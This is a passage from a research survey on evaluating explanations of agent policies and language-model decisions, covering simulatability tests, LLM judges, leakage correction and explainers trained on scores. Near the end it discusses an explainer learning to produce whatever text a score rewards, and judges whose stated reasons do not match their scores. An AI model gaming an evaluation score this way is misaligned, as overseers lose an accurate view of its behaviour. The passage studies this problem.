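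Simulatability also gives only a yes or no, which greatly weakens a metric. For Qwen on fact-checking, filler tokens scored 0.83 when the researchers measured the change in the answer's probability and 0.50 when they recorded only whether the answer changed. If a policy returns only an action, an investigator must average over many edits to get a graded score.

The test needs checking too, because if an edit fails to change the model as intended, the supposedly wrong explanation may be right. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the matching explanation was less surprising to the edited model than the other one. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but on analogies it was less than half the time, probably because those edits contradict very familiar facts, such as the names of capital cities. All the most extreme CC-SHAP scores come from the analogies, so they are weak evidence.

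The method works only for metrics that can score an explanation supplied from outside. A stability test has to run the explainer again on a changed input, so the method can't assess it. The experiment also didn't include any policies for games or robots. For those, the nearest equivalent is to write the policy by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did for their search-and-rescue agents, and see which metrics give the true strategy the best score.

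Many weak metrics check only whether an explanation and a decision agree. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a model first writes an intermediate structure, and a fixed program computes the decision that the structure implies. If the model's own decision matches, the model is self-consistent, but it may have taken a shortcut from the input to the decision without using the structure. The stricter score requires a match both before and after the researchers edit the structure. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies the same idea inside the network. It removes the concepts shared by the written reasoning and the answer, then measures how far the answer's probability falls. This is a better test than counting shared concepts, but nobody can run it on a black box.

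### Language models as judges

Researchers often use another language model to score explanations, because experts are slow and expensive. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, compared such judges with human experts. They had seven language models explain moves in CartPole and Lunar Lander, and scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on two criteria. Soundness is whether the explanation is right about what the action does and how it serves the goal. Fidelity is whether it mentions the features with the highest scores in a table of feature importance, which the explaining model had also received.

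GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 then scored 198 of the Lunar Lander explanations by majority vote. Their scores matched the experts' in 76% of cases for soundness and 72% for fidelity. Giving every explanation a 2 would have matched the experts almost as often. They had rated 148 of the 198 explanations fully sound, so it would have matched 75% of their soundness scores, and it would have matched 71% of their fidelity scores.

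Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is fairer to the judges. It came to 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity, which is moderately good. (The abstract gives 0.77.) The breakdown for soundness shows where the judges went wrong:

| Experts' verdict | Explanations | Judges agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound (0) | 38 | 66% |
| Vague or incomplete (1) | 12 | 8% |
| Sound (2) | 148 | 84% |

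Seven of the 38 unsound explanations got full marks. Belouadah and colleagues then planted typical mistakes in good explanations, which brought the number of unsound ones to 95, and the judges caught 76 of them, or 80%. If the verdicts on the original 38 stayed the same, the judges caught about 25 of those (66%) and about 51 of the 57 with planted mistakes (89%). The planted mistakes were probably easier to spot than the ones that language models make unprompted. Belouadah and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more balanced set, but the share of bad explanations that a judge catches doesn't depend on how many good ones are in the set.

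The judges also tended to give full marks to fluent explanations that were only partly right. For example, they overlooked a vague remark about "stabilizing rotation" when it appeared next to the correct claim that the action reduced horizontal speed. They could also be too literal, treating "assists rightward movement" as a contradiction of "increases rightward movement". This problem mostly went away when the judge and the explainer came from the same family of models. However, a judge that shares the explainer's phrasing may also share its errors.

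These judges seem usable for ranking explainers by their average scores. Their rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.82 for soundness and 0.77 for fidelity. They aren't good enough to approve an individual explanation. The three models are old and newer ones may well do better, but someone would have to repeat the comparison with experts to know.

A judge usually gives reasons for its score. *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) tested whether those reasons can be trusted as a check on the score. Three open-weight models judged summaries and short stories. Each judge listed the errors in a text, with a comment and a severity from 1 to 5 for each, and then gave an overall score. The researchers altered the list and had the judge produce the score again. This is the state-edit test described earlier, with the judge as the policy.

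| Change to the list of errors | Share of scores that changed, lowest and highest |
|---|---|
| Every severity number raised by 1 | 13% to 34% |
| Every severity number raised by 2 and the comments made harsher to match | 26% to 79% |
| One new error of maximum severity covering the whole text | 19% to 71% |

(The ranges cover nine combinations of judge and dataset.)

In most combinations, at least half the scores didn't change, even though the new error came with a comment that it "completely compromises the quality" of the text. Some of this is reasonable, because a text that already has the lowest score can't drop further, and one slightly worse error need not change a score on a five-point scale. The cases where scores moved in the wrong direction are harder to justify. When one judge was assessing factual accuracy, making every error one point milder lowered the score of about 10% of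 the texts that had previously received the top score.

Terentowicz and colleagues mention an older system, TIGERScore, that avoids the problem because it calculates its score by adding up the penalties for the errors it lists. This guarantees that its reasons are faithful to its score, but its scores match human ratings less well. That trade-off seems worthwhile for explanations of policies.

### Can a reader predict the policy?

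Another way to judge an explanation is to see what someone can do with it. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced counterfactual simulatability for this purpose. A reader studies an explanation of one decision and predicts the model's output on other, related inputs. The test has two parts:

- Precision is the share of those predictions that turn out to be correct.
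- Generality is how varied the inputs are for which the explanation lets the reader make a prediction.

The trained taxi shows why both are necessary. It has to act in 400 states, and if it plays well, it picks up in the 12 where it shares a square with a waiting passenger. Here is what a reader would expect after three different explanations of the pickup at R:

| Explanation | States in which the reader expects a pickup | Correct | Precision |
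|---|---|---|---|
| "The passenger is here" | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| "The taxi is in a corner" | 64 | 9 | 0.14 |
| "The taxi and the passenger are on R and the destination is Y" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

An explanation that lists every feature of a state is perfectly precise but almost useless, because it lets the reader predict the policy's decision only in that state. Scoring explanations on precision alone would reward explanations that don't apply to any other state.

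Chen and colleagues applied the test to language models explaining their own answers. Precision was low, and it didn't correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) extended the test to longer outputs. Explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but helped much less with its medical suggestions. The score Kim and colleagues used for FAX is close to precision, with a language model as the reader, but it doesn't measure anything like generality.

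Human readers have tried something similar with game-playing agents. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) train extra models alongside the policy, one for each source of reward. Each model learns how strongly its source, such as a goal or a dangerous object, influences every state and action. When a user asks why the agent didn't go another way, the program simulates both routes, compares these influences and fills in a sentence. In one example, the explanation is that going down leads through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, while going up "feels safer". The method needs access to the agent's training, so it can't explain a finished black box.

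Eighty-one people watched an agent cross a room towards a green square and predicted whether it would go up or down. Some coloured shapes in the room were dangerous, but the participants weren't told which. In the first round, the researchers chose the dangerous shape after each person had answered, so that everyone was wrong and had something to learn. Only the next two rounds counted towards the results.

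| What people saw after each round | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 85.7% |
| The agent's average expected rewards for the two routes | 66.7% |
| Heatmap of the agent's expected rewards | 63.2% |
| Only the correct answer | 55.0% |

The groups had only about 20 people each, and only the difference between the top and bottom rows was significant. The test of understanding was also easy, since participants had just one hidden fact to learn and the sentence practically stated it. Still, they had to apply that fact to new rooms rather than just repeat an answer.

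In this study, people's opinions of their explanation were a decent guide to how well they predicted. Of those who called their explanation useful, 89% got both predictions right. Zhang and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had no clear preference for the explanations that helped them most. Feedback may explain the difference, but neither study tested this.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues also checked the extra models against the policy itself. When they simply combined the models' outputs, the result matched the agent's action 72% of the time, and 83% in states where at least one influence was strong. So the explanations are based on models that disagree with the agent in more than a quarter of states, mostly where little is at stake.

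### A summary that readers prefer

The largest of these user studies tested summaries of whole policies. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, a system that uses simple rules to turn an agent's episodes into text and GPT-4 Turbo to summarise them. Because the summaries vary from run to run, SySLLM generates several, computes an embedding of each and keeps one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual. The researchers tried it on seven agents in MiniGrid and two in Crafter.

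To check SySLLM's summaries, experts (graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning) watched two minutes of video of an agent and wrote their own summary. The researchers split the experts' and SySLLM's summaries into single claims and matched them by hand, giving half a point for a partial match. Recall is the share of the experts' claims that SySLLM's summary also contains, and precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts supported.

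Recall and precision both averaged 0.84. Admoni and colleagues describe them as consistently above 0.8, but some of their results were lower. Recall was 0.69 for an agent that fetches a key and unlocks a door, and only 0.50 for one expert's summary of that agent. For an agent that dodges moving obstacles, recall was 0.74 and precision was 0.77.

The matching also checks for unsupported claims. All the experts rejected a sentence saying that an agent "frequently checks for walls" in its path and on the squares beside it. Nobody can see in a video what an agent checks, so the claim might be true. Moving a wall and rerunning the policy would settle it, but the experts never queried the policy. They and GPT-4 Turbo could have inferred the same plausible but mistaken reason from the same behaviour, and that explanation would have scored as a success.

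Comparing a summary with the agent's results isn't enough either. Admoni and colleagues list the claim that one agent "jumps" a gap in a strip of lava, and cite a success rate of 1.00 as support. MiniGrid has no jump action. "Jumps" may only be loose wording for walking through the gap, but a success rate can't show how the agent got across.

The user study compared SySLLM's text summaries with video clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of HIGHLIGHTS that also selects for variety. Of the 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text, and they rated it significantly higher on all eight questions about quality. Each participant then received one kind of summary and had to pick out the agent it described from three short videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents, although the participants with text were significantly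 more confident about one of them.

Readers preferred SySLLM's explanations and were more confident with them, but they were no more accurate. Someone who had measured only preference would have reported a large improvement in understanding. The equal accuracy can still be read in SySLLM's favour, since its readers had only words to work from, while the other group just had to match clips to clips.

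### When the text gives the action away

An explanation that names the action it is about can also pass a prediction test without giving a reason, a problem known as leakage. Hase and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction, which works as follows for a policy:

1. A model predicts the action from the state alone, from the text alone, and from both together.
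2. If the text alone is enough for a correct prediction, the explanation counts as leaking.
3. Among the leaking explanations, subtract the accuracy with the state alone from the accuracy with both. Do the same among the rest.
4. Average the two differences, giving both groups equal weight.

Suppose two explainers each describe 100 decisions, and the model gets 50 right from the state alone.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
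|---|---|---|
| Leaking explanations | 80 | 20 |
| Correct predictions in that group, without and with the text | 40 and 80 | 10 and 20 |
| Other explanations | 20 | 80 |
| Correct predictions in that group, without and with the text | 10 and 9 | 40 and 60 |
| Unadjusted gain | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Leakage-adjusted gain | 0.225 | 0.375 |

Explainer A scores higher before the adjustment because most of its texts reveal the action. The rest make the predictions slightly worse. The adjusted score ranks B higher, which is surely right.

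But the adjustment creates its own problems. "The passenger is here" counts as leaking because anyone who knows the game can predict a pickup from it, even though it doesn't mention one. Action consistency is high when the action can be predicted from the text alone, so an explainer with perfect action consistency might have no explanations outside the leaking group, and the average would then be undefined. When one group is small, as with A, its 20 decisions count as much as the other 80.

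For a policy that can be queried, asking readers to predict its action in edited states is probably the better remedy. "The taxi picks up because it chose to" reveals the action in the original state, but doesn't help the reader predict what the taxi will do once the passenger has moved. Part of the score still doesn't reflect the explanation, because policies often take the same action in neighbouring states, and a reader who knows only the original action will often be right by guessing that it stays the same. The investigator should measure how accurate that guess is and subtract its accuracy from the score.

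### Training an explainer on its score

Once a score exists, researchers can train an explainer to raise it. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) trains a language model to explain the decisions of game-playing agents and of other language models. The explainer takes the context as input (for a game, the preceding states, actions and rewards) and writes an explanation of the decision. It then receives a reward and learns from it, as the taxi did when learning to drive.

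The reward comes from a rectified flow, a generative model that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. The rewards are therefore partly random, which is intended as an advantage because people disagree about how good the same explanation is. The prompt leaves out the action so that the explainer can't just restate it. But the explainer can still guess the action and write the guess down, and if the policy plays sensibly, general knowledge of the game will often be enough to guess it.

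With such training, the explainer may learn to produce whatever the score rewards. For example, training on scores from the judges that gave full marks to fluent, half-right explanations would reward the explainer for producing more of them.

Belouadah and colleagues provide some evidence on both sides, because one of their methods revises explanations to raise their scores. A language model drafts an explanation, a critic points out its faults, the model rewrites it and an evaluator scores the new version. After four rounds, the method keeps the version with the highest score. No model is trained, but the process favors text that scores well, much as training on the score would. The figures below are human scores for soundness in Lunar Lander, out of 2.

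| Model | Single draft | Search, model evaluates itself | Search, DeepSeek R1 evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

The texts that the evaluator preferred were also better by human standards, and a stronger evaluator helped every model. Both findings support optimising for a score. Using the stronger model only as the critic helped much less, and it did not help GPT-4o at all.

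But the search could also lower scores. Fine-tuning on about 500 explanations written by a stronger model, o1-preview, raised Llama 8B's score to 1.90 and Llama 70B's to 1.81. Running the search on the fine-tuned models then lowered the scores to 1.48 and 1.45. The researchers attribute the drop to prompts that the models hadn't seen in training, but a weak evaluator that picked the worse of two texts would produce the same drop. The experiments are small, with 15 test states per game, and soundness concerns the physics of the game more than the policy's reasons.

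Admoni makes the strongest claim that high scores do indicate good explanations. Her measure compares the features that drive a language model's decision with the features that its explanation emphasises. Training on preferences between explanations made the two match better without hurting the model's performance. She also found that this match was largely unrelated to accuracy, so training a model to give better answers can't be expected to improve its explanations. However, the three-page summary of this work gives no figures, and a higher score would not be very surprising when the same measure guided the training.

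Two other projects deal with that problem by checking the result against something else. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) presents a system that reads emotions and pain from facial movements. Its two main scores reward the same behavior it was trained for, which is to respond when a relevant movement changes and not when an irrelevant one does. The paper therefore adds a check on pain. The standard pain score is a fixed formula over six facial movements, so a good explanation should name those six. This check is useful but imperfect, because a network can reach the score the formula gives by using other cues.

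*LIFT* (2025) trains language models by intervening on steps of their written reasoning, then measures the outcome differently, by cutting off a step and everything after it and recording how far the probability of the answer falls. Similarly, researchers could train an explainer for policies on predictions about one kind of state edit and test it on another kind or on human readers.

Training is in one way safer for a black-box policy than for a language model that explains itself, because the policy stays fixed and the training can change only the text. When a model both decides and explains, a rising score may mean that its explanations have become more accurate or that its decisions have shifted to match them. Such a shift may be welcome, but it changes the model that the researchers set out to explain.

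The choice of policies matters as much as the choice of score. An explainer trained only on competent taxis could get a high reward by describing how competent taxis drive in general. The policies held out for the final test should therefore include odd ones, like the taxi that tries to pick up a passenger in every corner.
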